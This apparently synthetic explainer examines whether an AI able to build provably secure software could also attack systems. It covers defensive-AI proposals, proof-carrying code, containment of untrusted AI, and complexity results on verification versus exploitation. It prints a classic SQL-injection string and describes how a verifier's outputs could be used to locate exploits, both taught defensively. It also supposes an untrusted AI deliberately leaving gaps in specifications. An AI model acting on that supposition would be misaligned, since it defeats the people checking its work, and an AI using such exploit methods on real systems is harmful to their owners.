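# The "Schrödinger's AI" dilemma: could an AI that builds perfect security be unable to attack it?

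## The dilemma and the terms it uses

The "Schrödinger's AI" dilemma is a puzzle about plans for surviving powerful artificial intelligence. Some of these plans depend on an AI that can make computer systems impossible to break into. They also assume that this AI is not a dangerous attacker, since it would then just replace one threat with another. These requirements seem to conflict, because an AI that can secure every computer would apparently need to know where computers are weak, and that knowledge would also help it attack them. The informal name alludes to Erwin Schrödinger's thought experiment about a cat in a sealed box that counts as both alive and dead until somebody looks. The AI in the puzzle would similarly have to be both strong and weak.

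Proposals to use AI for defense are common. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) calls on American policymakers to invest in defensive AI for digital infrastructure, partly because export controls on chips have limits. Otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, want defensive AI for cybersecurity, biosecurity and physical infrastructure. They admit that a hostile AI could break the whole framework by winning decisively in any one of these domains. Such plans can work if people have good reason to trust the defending AI, so the dilemma is most serious for plans that try to do without that trust.

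### A login form and its flaw

Suppose a clinic runs a website where patients read their medical records. To log in, a patient types a name and a password into a form. The program behind the form pastes both into a database query like "find the user whose name is '…' and whose password is '…'". If the database returns a match, the program lets the visitor in.

Pasting the password straight into the question is a mistake, because a visitor can type `' OR '1'='1` instead of a password. The first quotation mark ends the password early, and the database reads the rest as part of the question. It now looks for a user with that name and an empty password, or for any user if 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, every user matches and the program lets the visitor in.

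The flaw in the program is a *vulnerability* because it lets someone make the system do what its owners meant to forbid. The string of characters is an *exploit*, a working procedure that uses the vulnerability to cause harm or gain control. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Here the programmer would rewrite a few lines so that the database always treats typed text as text.

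A patch fixes one flaw. To define what it would mean to have none, the clinic needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. In their proposal *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Tegmark and the computer scientist Omohundro point out that it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. The clinic's specification might require that, whatever a visitor types, the program show a patient's records only if the visitor has typed that patient's name and password.

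The difficult part is "whatever a visitor types", because a password box that accepts up to 20 characters from the 95 on a standard keyboard has about 3.6 × 10³⁹ possible contents, far too many to test. In *formal verification*, someone instead writes a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification for every input. A *proof checker*, a small program that doesn't have to find the proof itself, then confirms each step.

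A system then has *perfect security* if no attacker of a stated kind can break a stated specification. The clinic's proof might cover attackers who can only type into the form, but not a burglar who steals the server. A swindler who phones a patient and tricks her into revealing her password does not break the specification, because he logs in with valid credentials. Nobody can prove a system secure against everyone and for every purpose, and it is not clear that anyone could even define such security.

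### Five abilities

Securing the clinic's form, or breaking it, can call on at least five abilities, and the word "capability" tends to run them together.

*Building* means writing a login program that works. Its most demanding form is *secure construction*, which means writing a new program together with a proof that it is secure, so that nobody has to search it for flaws afterwards. *Checking* means confirming that a given proof is correct. A *general verifier* would be far more powerful than a proof checker, because it could decide, for any program, whether it is secure.

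*Finding* a flaw means noticing that a stray quotation mark in the password box produces a strange error, and understanding why. *Exploiting* it means using that knowledge to write input that opens the records and, on a real system, getting past any filters and alarms. *Repairing* it means removing the flaw without breaking the rest of the program. This is harder than it sounds, because a simple fix such as banning quotation marks would also lock out patients with names like O'Brien.

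At a low level of skill, a person or machine can clearly have some of these abilities without the others. Many programmers write working forms and never notice the flaw in them, and a laptop running a proof checker can check but can do none of the other four things. People disagree about whether this is still possible at the level of skill that securing the world's important systems would take.

### The argument in steps

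With these terms the dilemma becomes an argument whose premises people can accept or reject one at a time.

1. People can survive hostile AI only if their most important computer systems have perfect security against it.
2. People cannot achieve this by their own efforts, so an AI must do it for them.
3. To give a system perfect security, the AI must leave no vulnerability in it.
4. An AI can leave no vulnerability in a system only if it can find vulnerabilities at least as well as the attackers can.
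5. An AI that can find vulnerabilities in one system can find them in others, and needs little extra skill to exploit them.
6. So an AI that can do the job is a dangerous attacker.
7. People have no good reason to trust the intentions of such an AI.
8. So every AI is either too weak for the job or too dangerous to use for it.

The steps in the list come from different authors. Tegmark and Omohundro hold something close to the first two. They think malicious AIs will very likely find and exploit the vulnerabilities of any system that lacks a proof of safety. They want AI to build the secure systems because proving even one operating system secure took people a "gargantuan effort". The link between defending and attacking comes from Chris van Merwijk's forum post *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*.

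There are several ways to resist the argument. Most security in practice aims to make attacks difficult rather than impossible, and that may sometimes be enough. Someone who already has an AI with trustworthy goals can reject the seventh premise, but then the hard part of the problem has been solved elsewhere. Another option is to use *safeguards* (refusal training, classifiers and access rules), which limit what a model does for its users. Safeguards don't remove the model's ability to attack, so they affect whether people can use a dangerous attacker safely but give no reason to think the model isn't a dangerous attacker.

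The argument depends mostly on its fourth and fifth premises. The fourth assumes that leaving no vulnerabilities in a system requires hunting for them, but it may be possible to build a secure system without doing so. The fifth assumes that an AI that can find vulnerabilities in its own code can also find them in strangers' code, and that it can exploit the ones it finds. Either assumption could be false.

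### What "attack it" can mean

The question of whether an AI could attack a perfect defence it built resembles the old riddle of whether an omnipotent being can make a stone too heavy for it to lift. The question is less puzzling once it is clear what the AI would be attacking.

If the finished defence has perfect security, no attacker of the stated kind can break it, including the AI that built it. This is not a paradox, and cryptographers are used to it. The security technologist Bruce Schneier explains in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (2026) that adding one bit to a key adds slightly to the defender's work and doubles the attacker's. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If the cipher is sound, a designer who loses the key has no advantage over a stranger. Schneier adds that computer security in general is much more evenly balanced, with new attacks and new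 defences in a fast arms race. Ciphers therefore show that people can build defences they cannot break, but how much ordinary software could be made that secure remains an open question.

The builder of a system may know better than anyone what its specification leaves out. An AI that has proved the clinic's form secure against typed input could still know that the server room has a weak lock. Breaking in through the server room would not, strictly speaking, be an attack on the perfect defence, because it breaks nothing that the proof covers, but it could still harm the clinic.

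Whether the AI could break the drafts that come before the finished product depends on how it works. If it repeatedly looks for flaws in a draft and repairs them, it must be able to find those flaws, and probably to exploit them too, because a working exploit is the surest sign that a flaw is real. Some human defenders already work this way with AI. Una-May O'Reilly, a research scientist at MIT, told MIT News' *3 Questions* that her team designs AI attackers that can do what real ones do, to expose weaknesses before hackers find them. An AI that works by secure construction would instead run into proofs that fail. A failed proof may mean that the draft has a flaw, or only that the AI hasn't found the right proof, and it doesn't provide a string of characters that opens the records. In either case the drafts guard nothing yet, so breaking them harms nobody directly, but the ability to break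 them is a clue to what else the AI can do.

The danger is to other people's systems. Hospitals, banks and power grids run on *legacy software*, which is software already in use that its makers built without proofs of security. Even if the AI builds a perfect defence for one customer, the rest remain exposed to an AI that can find and exploit flaws in their programs. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) count the spread of capable AI hackers among the developments that would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. A hospital faces much the same danger whether the AI acts on its own, obeys a malicious user or is stolen.

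An AI might eventually be able to repair everyone's software as it finds flaws. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier imagines a "self-healing network" in which AI agents scan software continuously and patch each vulnerability on discovery. He notes that software licences would have to change first, because vendors currently decide when patches come out. Until a flaw is patched, a description of it is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. An AI that quickly finds flaws in systems whose owners patch slowly will therefore create many opportunities for attack.

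The concern should be whether an AI can learn to build perfect defences without learning to break into the software that everyone else still uses, rather than whether it could attack its own perfect defence, which is easy to answer.

### The symmetry thesis

Van Merwijk's post makes the clearest case for answering no. It addresses people who are sceptical of AI risk because they think humanity can just decline to build dangerous AI. He replies that somebody may build a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human interests, and that people will then need an aligned AI to defend them. He argues that a defensive AI needs "broadly speaking all the capabilities of the misaligned AI systems that it defends against" if it is to protect people indefinitely from existential threats without itself harming humanity's potential.

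He takes "capabilities" to mean that a defensive AI with the same resources as the attacker must be basically capable of doing all the damage the attacker could do with them. The defender may be better or worse than the attacker at a given skill, and may need extra skills. A counter-terrorism officer, for example, has to shoot and search for weak points, as a terrorist does, but also has to track suspects. His other analogy is computer security, where malicious hackers who change sides become useful security professionals, and security professionals could write malware if they wanted to.

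Van Merwijk offers three mechanisms that might make the thesis true.

The first is a shared *world-model*, an understanding of how the relevant part of the world works. The attacker plans to find and exploit one vulnerability and the defender plans to deal with all of them, but both have to understand programming, operating systems and networks, and how flaws arise in them. A commenter under the post objected that very few hackers or security staff understand computers comprehensively, and that most work several layers of abstraction above the hardware. Van Merwijk answered that both groups understand computers at the level their work requires, and that this is basically the same knowledge. His answer seems right about people who patch software. It is less obviously right about someone who writes proofs, who has to know exactly what each instruction does but needs much less of a feel for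 the mistakes programmers make.

Defenders, like attackers, have to find vulnerabilities, especially where a single failure would do so much damage that they cannot wait for an attacker to reveal one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* (Schneier, 2018) lists tasks that AI might perform for both sides, including adapting to an adversary's actions and generalising lessons from single incidents. This shared search for flaws is hard to avoid in legacy software, because the flaws already exist and defenders have to find them before they can remove them.

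The last mechanism is that asymmetric contests contain symmetric ones. An occupying army and a guerrilla force fight very different wars, but when their soldiers meet in a gunfight, both sides need marksmanship and coordination for the same reasons. A computing example might be an intruder and an administrator fighting for control of a machine the intruder has already entered. The mechanism applies most once a defence has partly failed, so it applies least to a defence that nobody can get through.

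Van Merwijk gives the main exception himself. An attacker has to show that some vulnerability exists, while a defender has to show that none does, a contrast that hsaghir (2026) also draws. But a few general measures can rule out whole categories of attack, so the defender doesn't have to check possible vulnerabilities one by one or understand the particular attacks. His example is formally verified software, which he says "requires very different capabilities than hacking does". In the discussion he also cited seL4, an operating-system kernel that its developers formally verified, and called their work an entirely different kind of action from finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it.

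This concession weakens the thesis more than van Merwijk acknowledges. If verification needs different skills, an AI might have those skills and lack the attacker's. The defender would then not need everything the attacker has, at least for any system that people can build afresh with a proof. The thesis still applies to legacy software and to threats that nobody knows how to specify formally. Van Merwijk has such threats in mind too, since he is concerned with existential danger in general and gives a lethal pandemic as one example. His conclusion that weak AI cannot defend against strong AI is therefore stronger than his mechanisms support. He himself describes the post as not well argued for and suspects that the thesis is too strong as stated.

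The symmetry thesis could be confused with the *strategy-stealing assumption*, according to which humans can answer any strategy that a misaligned AI uses to gain power with a similar strategy of their own. When another commenter compared the two, van Merwijk suggested that the symmetry thesis requires a defensive AI to be at least as capable as the attacker, while the strategy-stealing assumption implies that it need not be more capable. He thought that neither was entirely right.

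### Provably safe systems

The plan Tegmark and Omohundro put forward in 2023 depends more than any other well-known plan on an AI being able to build perfect security without being able to attack it. They expect any artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people in every area, to hack as well as the best human hackers of the day. They rely on mathematical proof rather than on training such systems to have good values, since other people will run AIs with bad ones. However intelligent a machine becomes, it cannot prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible.

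Their central tool is *proof-carrying code*, a program that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. They credit the idea to George Necula's 1998 thesis. They divide making such a program into four tasks: discovering the algorithms and knowledge it needs, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. AI can do most of this. Humans control the specification, with AI helping them make it complete, and the AI must never write the proof checker.

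The clinic's staff would first settle on a specification *S*. An untrusted AI would then send them a login program *P* and a text *π* meant to prove that *P* satisfies *S*. The proof checker goes through *π* line by line. If every step follows, *P* satisfies *S* and the clinic can run it; otherwise, the clinic discards *P*. This reasoning doesn't depend on who wrote *P* and *π*. A brilliant and malicious AI can refuse to help or waste the clinic's time with rubbish, but it cannot get a program that violates *S* past a correct checker.

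The clinic does have to trust the checker, but the scheme is attractive because checkers can be tiny. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) mentions one with 350 lines of Python, short enough for a person to read and understand. He compares a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI will make the search manageable by splitting long proofs into shorter ones. In their simplified arithmetic, finding one proof of length 2*n* means searching 2²ⁿ candidates, while finding two separate proofs of length *n* means searching only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. If *n* is 20, that is about two million candidates instead of about a trillion.

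They expect the finished programs to be ordinary code, because they consider neural networks too messy to verify. A network would learn how to do a task, and a second process would extract what it had learned and rewrite it as code. In a toy example Tegmark describes, he and Ziming Liu trained a small network to add binary numbers, and an automated method turned the network into Python code. He and Liu then used Dafny, a language for verified programming, to prove that the code adds any two numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. Addition is much simpler than an operating system, but the example includes every stage of the plan.

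The last part of the design is *provably compliant hardware*, which would run code only if it came with a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then the chips that run advanced AI, the factories that make those chips and their supply chains.

The scheme is limited because the checker tests only for *S*. A login program that demands valid credentials but also deletes all the records at midnight would pass, because the clinic's specification doesn't cover deletion. Instead of having to trust the AI, the clinic now needs a complete specification, and an untrusted AI that helps write it may leave something out on purpose.

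Proof-carrying code thus gives a partial answer to the dilemma. It lets people use the work of a dangerous attacker without trusting the attacker, so the AI's intentions hardly matter for the finished defence. It does not make the AI harmless to other people's systems. The AI has to run on some computer while it writes its programs and proofs, and most of the world's software still has no proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge a version of this difficulty. They grant that a system may need to be at the level of AGI to turn its own tacit knowledge into code, so that part of their method might become available only after people have built AGI, which some researchers think would already be too late.

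One response is to lock the AI up while it works. The British government's research agency ARIA funds a programme along these lines called Safeguarded AI. The researcher known as davidad, who directed the programme until recently, describes it in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. In his description, people treat unsafe AI "kind of like uranium" and keep it inside an engineered containment vessel. They let out only software and small neural networks that carry proofs, which they verify before use. Such a vessel would protect everyone else's computers for as long as it held. Its builders would have to secure it with existing methods, because the AI that might supply better ones would be inside it.

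## What logic and complexity theory say about checking and attacking

The dilemma's fourth premise is that to leave no vulnerability in a system, an AI must be able to find vulnerabilities at least as well as the attackers can. Part of this claim is about computation and doesn't depend on how any particular AI model works. Theorists have long compared deciding whether a problem has a solution with producing one, and their results also apply to deciding whether a program has a flaw and producing an input that triggers it. These results strongly support the premise if the AI has to judge other people's programs, but support it much less if the AI can write its own.

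### Two opposite claims

An attacker needs at least one input that breaks the program, and a defender needs there to be none. If B(x) means "input x makes the program violate its specification", the attacker's claim is ∃x B(x), "there is an x such that B(x)", and the defender's is ∀x ¬B(x), "for every x, not B(x)". Exactly one of these claims is true of any given program and specification.

An attacker needs only one example to prove that a system has a flaw. Typing `' OR '1'='1` into the clinic's login form, for instance, opens the records. *How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory* describes an exploit as "a constructive proof of vulnerability". A defender cannot prove by example that the form has no flaw, because after a million harmless passwords the next one might still open the records. Saghir's *The verification asymmetry* repeats the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's observation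 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. It adds that a working exploit gives a clearer reward for training AI models than a successful defence does.

Saghir goes too far in describing the defender's claim as one that nobody can check. People routinely prove claims about infinitely many cases. For example, any two even numbers have an even sum because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), so nobody has to try every pair. If a program has few enough possible inputs, running it on all of them is also a proof. Elsewhere in the essay, Saghir allows for formal proof but suspects that it may not scale, which is a reasonable worry about the effort involved.

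An input that triggers a flaw is enough to prove that the flaw exists, but a proof that a program has no flaws may have to be very long. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short evidence that anyone can check quickly. It includes the question "Does some input of this length crash the program within a million steps?", because anyone can run the program on a proposed input and see. The question "Is the program free of such inputs?" belongs to coNP, the class whose "no" answers have such evidence. Nobody knows whether every "yes" answer to a coNP question also has a short proof, and most theorists think that some do not. If they are right, some secure programs have no short proof of their security, although a defender who gets to choose the program can avoid these.

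### Seventeen questions

Suppose that a general verifier can judge any program, but outputs only "secure" or "insecure". Anyone who can run it on programs of their own choosing can use it to find flaws, even though it never gives a reason or reveals where a flaw is.

Imagine that the clinic has a program for looking up appointments. A patient's number goes into a 16-bit field, which can hold any whole number from 0 to 65,535. A tangled calculation *f*, written by a contractor who left years ago, turns the patient's number into a position in a table, and the program shows whatever is at that position:

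```
slot = f(number)
show table[slot]
```

The table has 1,000 entries, at positions 0 to 999. *f* gives a position in that range for every patient number except 46,131, for which it gives 1,004. Given that number, the program tries to read past the end of the table and crashes. The attacker knows none of this and wants to find the 16 bits of 46,131, which is 1011010000110011 in binary.

The attacker first runs the verifier on the program with "the program never crashes" as the specification. The verifier returns "insecure", so a crashing value exists. He then writes a wrapper that passes a number to the program only if it begins with certain bits, and otherwise rejects it with a harmless error message. If the wrapper accepts only numbers that begin with 0, the wrapped program can crash only if the crashing value begins with 0. Suppose the verifier returns "secure" for this wrapped program.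 The crashing value must then begin with 1, so the attacker changes the wrapper to accept only numbers that begin with 10, and so on.

| Question | Numbers the wrapper lets through | Verifier's output | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all, 0 to 65,535 | insecure | a crashing value exists |
| 2 | beginning 0: 0 to 32,767 | secure | first bit is 1 |
| 3 | beginning 10: 32,768 to 49,151 | insecure | second bit is 0 |
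| 4 | beginning 100: 32,768 to 40,959 | secure | third bit is 1 |
| 5 | beginning 1010: 40,960 to 45,055 | secure | fourth bit is 1 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 17 | 46,130 only | secure | last bit is 1, so the value is 46,131 |

Seventeen questions are enough, one to check whether a crashing value exists and one for each bit. Trying numbers at random would take about 33,000 attempts on average, which a computer can easily do. The difference matters for longer inputs, because a field of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible contents but takes only *n* + 1 questions. The clinic's password box, with its 3.6 × 10³⁹ possible contents, would take 133 questions. If several values crash the program, this procedure finds the smallest, because it always tries 0 before 1.

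The method is a *search-to-decision reduction*, which finds a solution by using a procedure for deciding whether one exists as a subroutine. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, gives the standard version for *satisfiability*, the problem of whether the variables in a logical formula can take values that make the whole formula true. The reduction sets the first variable to false and checks whether the rest of the formula still has a solution. If it does, the variable stays false, and if it doesn't, the variable becomes true. The same step is then repeated for each remaining variable. Hadzilacos (2025), in *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility*, uses the same procedure but first checks whether any solution exists, which accounts for the 1 in *n* + 1. Katz also proves that there is a reduction like this for every *NP-complete* problem. These are the hardest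 problems in NP, and every other problem in NP can be translated into any of them. His proof relies on checking whether there is a solution that starts with given bits, and the wrapper uses the verifier to make the same check.

None of this is advanced, and Princeton University's *COS226 Precept 11* (2025) sets the satisfiability case as a class exercise. The reduction matters for the dilemma because it doesn't depend on how the verifier works. Course notes from the University of Toronto describe the subroutine in such a reduction as a black box, which the surrounding algorithm may use many times but may not inspect or modify. The verifier could therefore search for flaws, prove theorems or use a method nobody has thought of, and the reduction would still apply. Building the verifier to withhold the flaws it detects does not make it harmless. Engineers could restrict who uses it or have it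 refuse long runs of nearly identical programs. A strict limit on questions would also help, since each output reveals at most one bit. These safeguards would restrict how the verifier is used, but its underlying ability would remain.

### From a crash to an exploit

An attacker who knows that 46,131 crashes the appointment program can crash it, but can't yet read anyone's records. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, Dullien defines a *security property* as a statement in the specification about what an attacker must not be able to achieve, and he separates malfunctions that violate one from the many that don't.

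In *Automatic Exploit Generation*, a group at Carnegie Mellon University reports feeding crude test inputs to 1,168 programs from a version of the Debian operating system in 2012. In about 13 minutes, they found 756 crashes, caused by 52 distinct bugs in 29 programs. A developer would want to know which of those bugs an attacker could use. Some bugs break the programming language's rules but are unlikely to be exploitable. For example, a program might write 12 bytes into a space meant for 11, but most compilers leave a little padding after that space.

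A general verifier closes this apparent gap in the case for inseparability. The Carnegie Mellon group treat the search for exploits as program verification "with a twist". Ordinary verification starts from a statement of safety and tries to show that the program satisfies it. The group instead start from a precise statement of what it means for an attacker to take control, and look for a way through the program that makes it true. One of their main points is that better methods for proving programs safe may also produce better methods for generating exploits. In the worked example, the attacker would replace "the program never crashes" with "no input gives an outsider control" and ask his questions again. He would need more of them, because an input that takes control is usually longer than one that causes a crash, but the bits he recovered would be the exploit itself.

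He needs a verifier that accepts any specification he writes. If it could check only whether programs crash, he would have to do the rest of the work himself.

### Proof or counterexample

Some existing tools make the seventeen questions unnecessary. *Model checking* verifies systems that have a finite number of possible states, where a state is the complete contents of the system's memory at one moment. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009), the Turing Award lecture by the method's inventors, describes it as an intelligent exhaustive search. In its simplest form, the tool starts from the system's initial state, adds every state that can follow it, then every state that can follow those, and continues until it finds no new ones. If it never reaches a forbidden state, the completed search proves that no sequence of events leads to one. If it does reach one, it can retrace its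 path to give a *counterexample*, a sequence of events that breaks the specification.

"The forbidden state never occurs, whatever happens" and "some course of events leads to the forbidden state" are negations of each other, so a search that settles one settles the other. The same search therefore produces either a proof for the defender or a way for an attacker to reach that state, and nobody knows in advance which.

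When a system failed a requirement that something hold in all circumstances, an early model checker called EMC reported the failure but gave no counterexample. Michael Browne added counterexamples to a successor in 1984. Clarke and colleagues say the importance of counterexamples is impossible to overestimate, since some people use model checkers only to get them. *Counterexamples in Model Checking* (Debbi, 2018) also counts them among the method's major advantages over other formal methods. Gavin Lowe used a tool of this type in the 1990s to find an attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol. A verifier can therefore report that a program is insecure without showing how, but engineers have strong reason to make it produce counterexamples, because a developer who learns only that the program is insecure has little idea what to repair.

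### Why nobody has a general verifier

No verifier can always be right about every program, although the seventeen questions assume one that is. Suppose such a verifier, V, existed. Someone could then write a program that runs V on itself and does the opposite of what V predicts. If V returns "secure", the program publishes the clinic's records, and if V returns "insecure", it stops harmlessly, so V is wrong either way. Alan Turing used an argument like this in 1936 to show that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, which makes the question *undecidable*. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

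Undecidability matters less in practice than it seems to. Turing's argument assumes machines with unlimited memory, but as Dullien points out, real programs run on computers with finite memory and so have a finite number of states. The prankster's program must contain V, so it is bigger than V, and a verifier that only has to handle programs up to a certain size can avoid the problem. Clarke and Lerda's *Model Checking* surveys tools that check some properties even of systems with an unbounded number of states.

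The amount of computation required is the more serious obstacle. A counter of *n* bits has 2ⁿ states, and a system of *n* independent processes with *m* states each can have *m*ⁿ. Clarke and colleagues put the practical limit for listing states one by one at around a million. A single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. Later methods represent sets of states compactly and can handle many systems of astronomical size, but only when the systems have helpful regularities. In the worst case, this state explosion is unavoidable unless the widely believed conjecture that P differs from PSPACE is false.

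A fast general verifier would also break most of the world's encryption, which is another reason to doubt that anyone will build one. Suppose a spy has intercepted a message encrypted with a 128-bit key and knows how the message begins. He writes a program that takes a key as input, decrypts the message with it, and deliberately crashes if the result begins the right way. With enough known text, only the true key causes a crash. He runs the verifier on versions of this program, each limited to a chosen set of keys, and finds the true key in 129 runs instead of trying up to 2¹²⁸ keys. If modern ciphers are sound, no fast general verifier is possible.

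Real verifiers cannot always reach an answer. Consider one that returns "secure" only when it has found a proof and otherwise returns "don't know". It never reports a flaw, but it can still help an attacker. He can wrap the appointment program so that it accepts only a chosen range of patient numbers, and see which ranges the tool certifies. If it certifies everything except numbers beginning with 1011, he has 4,096 candidates to try instead of 65,536. A tool that certifies nothing about the program doesn't help him. How much a tool helps attackers depends on how precisely it can tell safe parts of other people's programs from unsafe ones. That precision is also most of what makes it valuable to a defender of legacy software.

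The reduction also has limits. It works because the attacker can wrap any program and get another program that a general verifier must judge. Narrower tools, such as tests for prime numbers, may not allow this. If *p* is an odd prime, 2 multiplied by itself *p* − 1 times always leaves a remainder of 1 on division by *p*. For 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. This shows that 15 is not prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5. Hadzilacos notes that a fast method is known for deciding whether any number, however large, is prime, while nobody knows a fast method for finding factors. Answers to questions like "does it have a factor below 1,000?" would let someone narrow down the factors, but a test for primality cannot provide them. *The Complexity of Decision Versus Search*, by Bellare and Goldwasser, shows that under a natural assumption there are problems in NP for which no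 reduction from finding to deciding exists. A verifier that could judge only a restricted family of programs, and rejected wrapped ones, might therefore detect flaws without being able to locate them. Nobody has shown that a verifier useful for real software could be restricted in this way.

### Programs chosen because they are easy to prove

The clinic has another option, which is to change the program so that the question about *f* no longer matters:

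```
slot = f(number)
if 0 ≤ slot ≤ 999:
    show table[slot]
else:
    show "no such appointment"
```

Assume that *f* always finishes and returns a whole number. The proof that this version never reads outside the table takes three steps. The program reads the table only inside the "if" branch. It enters that branch only when `slot` is between 0 and 999. The table has an entry at every position from 0 to 999.

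This proof contains neither the number 46,131 nor any information about how *f* works. A programmer could add the check and write the proof without learning that the old version had a flaw, let alone which input triggered it. The check also covers any other bad values *f* might have. Van Merwijk had this kind of measure in mind when he conceded that the claim in *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* might fail where a defender can rule out whole categories of attack.

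Securing a program can be far easier than breaking it. Suppose the field had 128 bits instead of 16, and *f* were a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to run backwards. Finding the one crashing value would then take about 2¹²⁷ attempts on average, more than all the world's computers could make. The bounds check and its proof would stay the same, so someone could still secure the program without being able to crash the unpatched version.

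However, the proof shows only that the new program never reads outside the table. The program may still read the wrong line. If *f* sends two patients to position 212, one of them will see the other's appointments. The programmer might study *f* until she understands it well enough to prove that this never happens, and she would probably discover any cases where it does. Or she might store each patient's number beside the appointment and have the program compare the numbers before showing anything. The comparison makes it easy to prove, again without any knowledge of *f*, that no patient sees another's appointments, though some patients may now be unable to see their own. Secure construction often makes proofs easier in this way, by adding a check, giving up some speed or dropping a feature. A defender who cannot accept such changes has to understand the code as it is.

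Dullien's paper gives a more demanding example, a small server that stores up to 5,000 passwords, each with a secret, and gives out a secret only to someone who supplies its password. The attacker may flip any single bit in the memory that holds the server's data, once, at a moment of his choice. Dullien writes one version of the server that keeps the pairs in a plain array and searches it from the start every time. A second, faster version keeps them in linked lists, where each item also holds the address of the next. Dullien shows that the attacker can exploit the linked-list version but can do no better than guess against the array. Since passwords have 32 bits, an attacker who gets 1,000 responses from the server against the array has at most 1,000 chances in 2³² of seeing the secret, or about one in 4.3 million.

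Dullien thinks that, given enough time to prepare, attackers can exploit most programs whose memory has been corrupted, even very simple ones, because complexity helps them. He based the attacker in his proof on the folklore of professional exploit writers, which he set out to make precise. The proof didn't require him to search for exploits, but choosing a realistic attacker did draw on knowledge of how attacks work. A builder who lacks that knowledge may prove a program secure against an unrealistic attacker.

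The history of verification also suggests that a method can help prove programs correct without helping much to find their bugs. Before model checking, people verified programs by writing proofs by hand. Clarke and colleagues say that these proofs gave only limited help in detecting bugs, and they count this among the reasons industry was slow to adopt the approach. They saw merit in constructing a program and its proof together, but thought in 2009 that the process was hard to automate. Experiments are needed to show whether AI systems can now do it for realistic software.

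Checking a proof takes little computation, even if finding one stays difficult. The Metamath checker that Tegmark and Omohundro describe runs in linear time, so a proof twice as long takes about twice as long to check. Checking a claimed exploit is also easy, because one can run it. But being able to check proofs or exploits does not make anyone able to find them.

### Ciphers and their designers

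The *one-time pad* is the clearest example of a cipher that its own designer cannot break. Sender and receiver share a key of random bits as long as the message, and the sender flips each message bit where the key has a 1. The message 1010 with the key 0110 becomes 1100. An eavesdropper who sees 1100 learns nothing about which four-bit message was sent, because each of the sixteen possibilities matches some key. The key 0110 gives 1010, for example, and 1111 gives 0011. If every key was equally likely, every message is exactly as likely after he sees the ciphertext as it was before. This argument is a complete proof of secrecy against attackers with unlimited computing power, including the inventor, and nobody has to study codebreaking to follow it.

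The one-time pad's secrecy proof also applies only to a particular specification, in which the key is random, secret and never used twice. If the sender uses the key for a second message, an eavesdropper can combine the two ciphertexts to cancel out the key and learn how the messages differ. The proof also does not cover the equipment. In 1943 a Bell Labs researcher found that a machine American forces used for one-time pads gave off radio pulses as it worked, and that someone with an oscilloscope elsewhere in the laboratory could read the message from them.

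Keys as long as the message are inconvenient, so nearly all practical encryption uses short ones and gives up perfect secrecy. Many modern schemes instead have a *security reduction*, a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that people believe is hard. Like the seventeen questions, the proof uses a hypothetical ability as a subroutine. In a scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979, the receiver picks two large primes and publishes their product *N*. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after division by *N*. Decrypting means finding a square root.

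If somebody had a machine that breaks the scheme for *N* = 77, which is 7 × 11, they could use it to factor 77. They pick a number, say 10, square it to get 100, and give the machine the remainder after dividing by 77, which is 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23 (10, 32, 45 and 67), and the machine returns one of them without being able to tell which was picked, since 23 could have come from any of them. If it returns 32, the difference from 10 is 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77. If it returns 45, the difference is 35, which shares the factor 7. If it returns 10 or 67, they try again with another number. Each attempt works half the time, so anyone who can break the scheme can soon factor *N*. Therefore, if nobody can factor *N*, nobody can break the scheme, including a designer who has thrown the primes away.

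The same arithmetic becomes an attack if the receiver lets strangers submit numbers and see them decrypted, because the receiver's computer then replaces the imaginary machine. The security proof assumes that the attacker can't get numbers decrypted this way.

The larger assumption, that factoring is hard, is unproven. Hadzilacos writes that "we hope" no fast method exists, because so much of cryptography depends on it. A large quantum computer could factor quickly, so the proof would offer little assurance against anyone who had one. If P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, practically every cipher with a short key fails. Security reductions therefore move the doubt to a few famous problems, which people trust because able mathematicians have attacked them for decades without success. A designer can write a reduction without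 being any good at breaking ciphers, but still relies on the failed attempts of people who are.

Schneier's best-known remark, that anyone can create an algorithm he himself cannot break, is about designs that lack even a reduction. *Schneier's Law* traces the idea to Charles Babbage, who observed in 1864 that everyone moderately acquainted with deciphering believes he can construct a cipher nobody else can read. Schneier complains that people then treat their own failure to break a system as evidence that it is unbreakable. When someone offers him a system and calls it secure, he wants to know what that person has broken. A reader's comment under the post quotes Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, recalling that Brian Snow of the US National Security Agency would never trust an algorithm from a designer who had not first spent a long time cracking codes.

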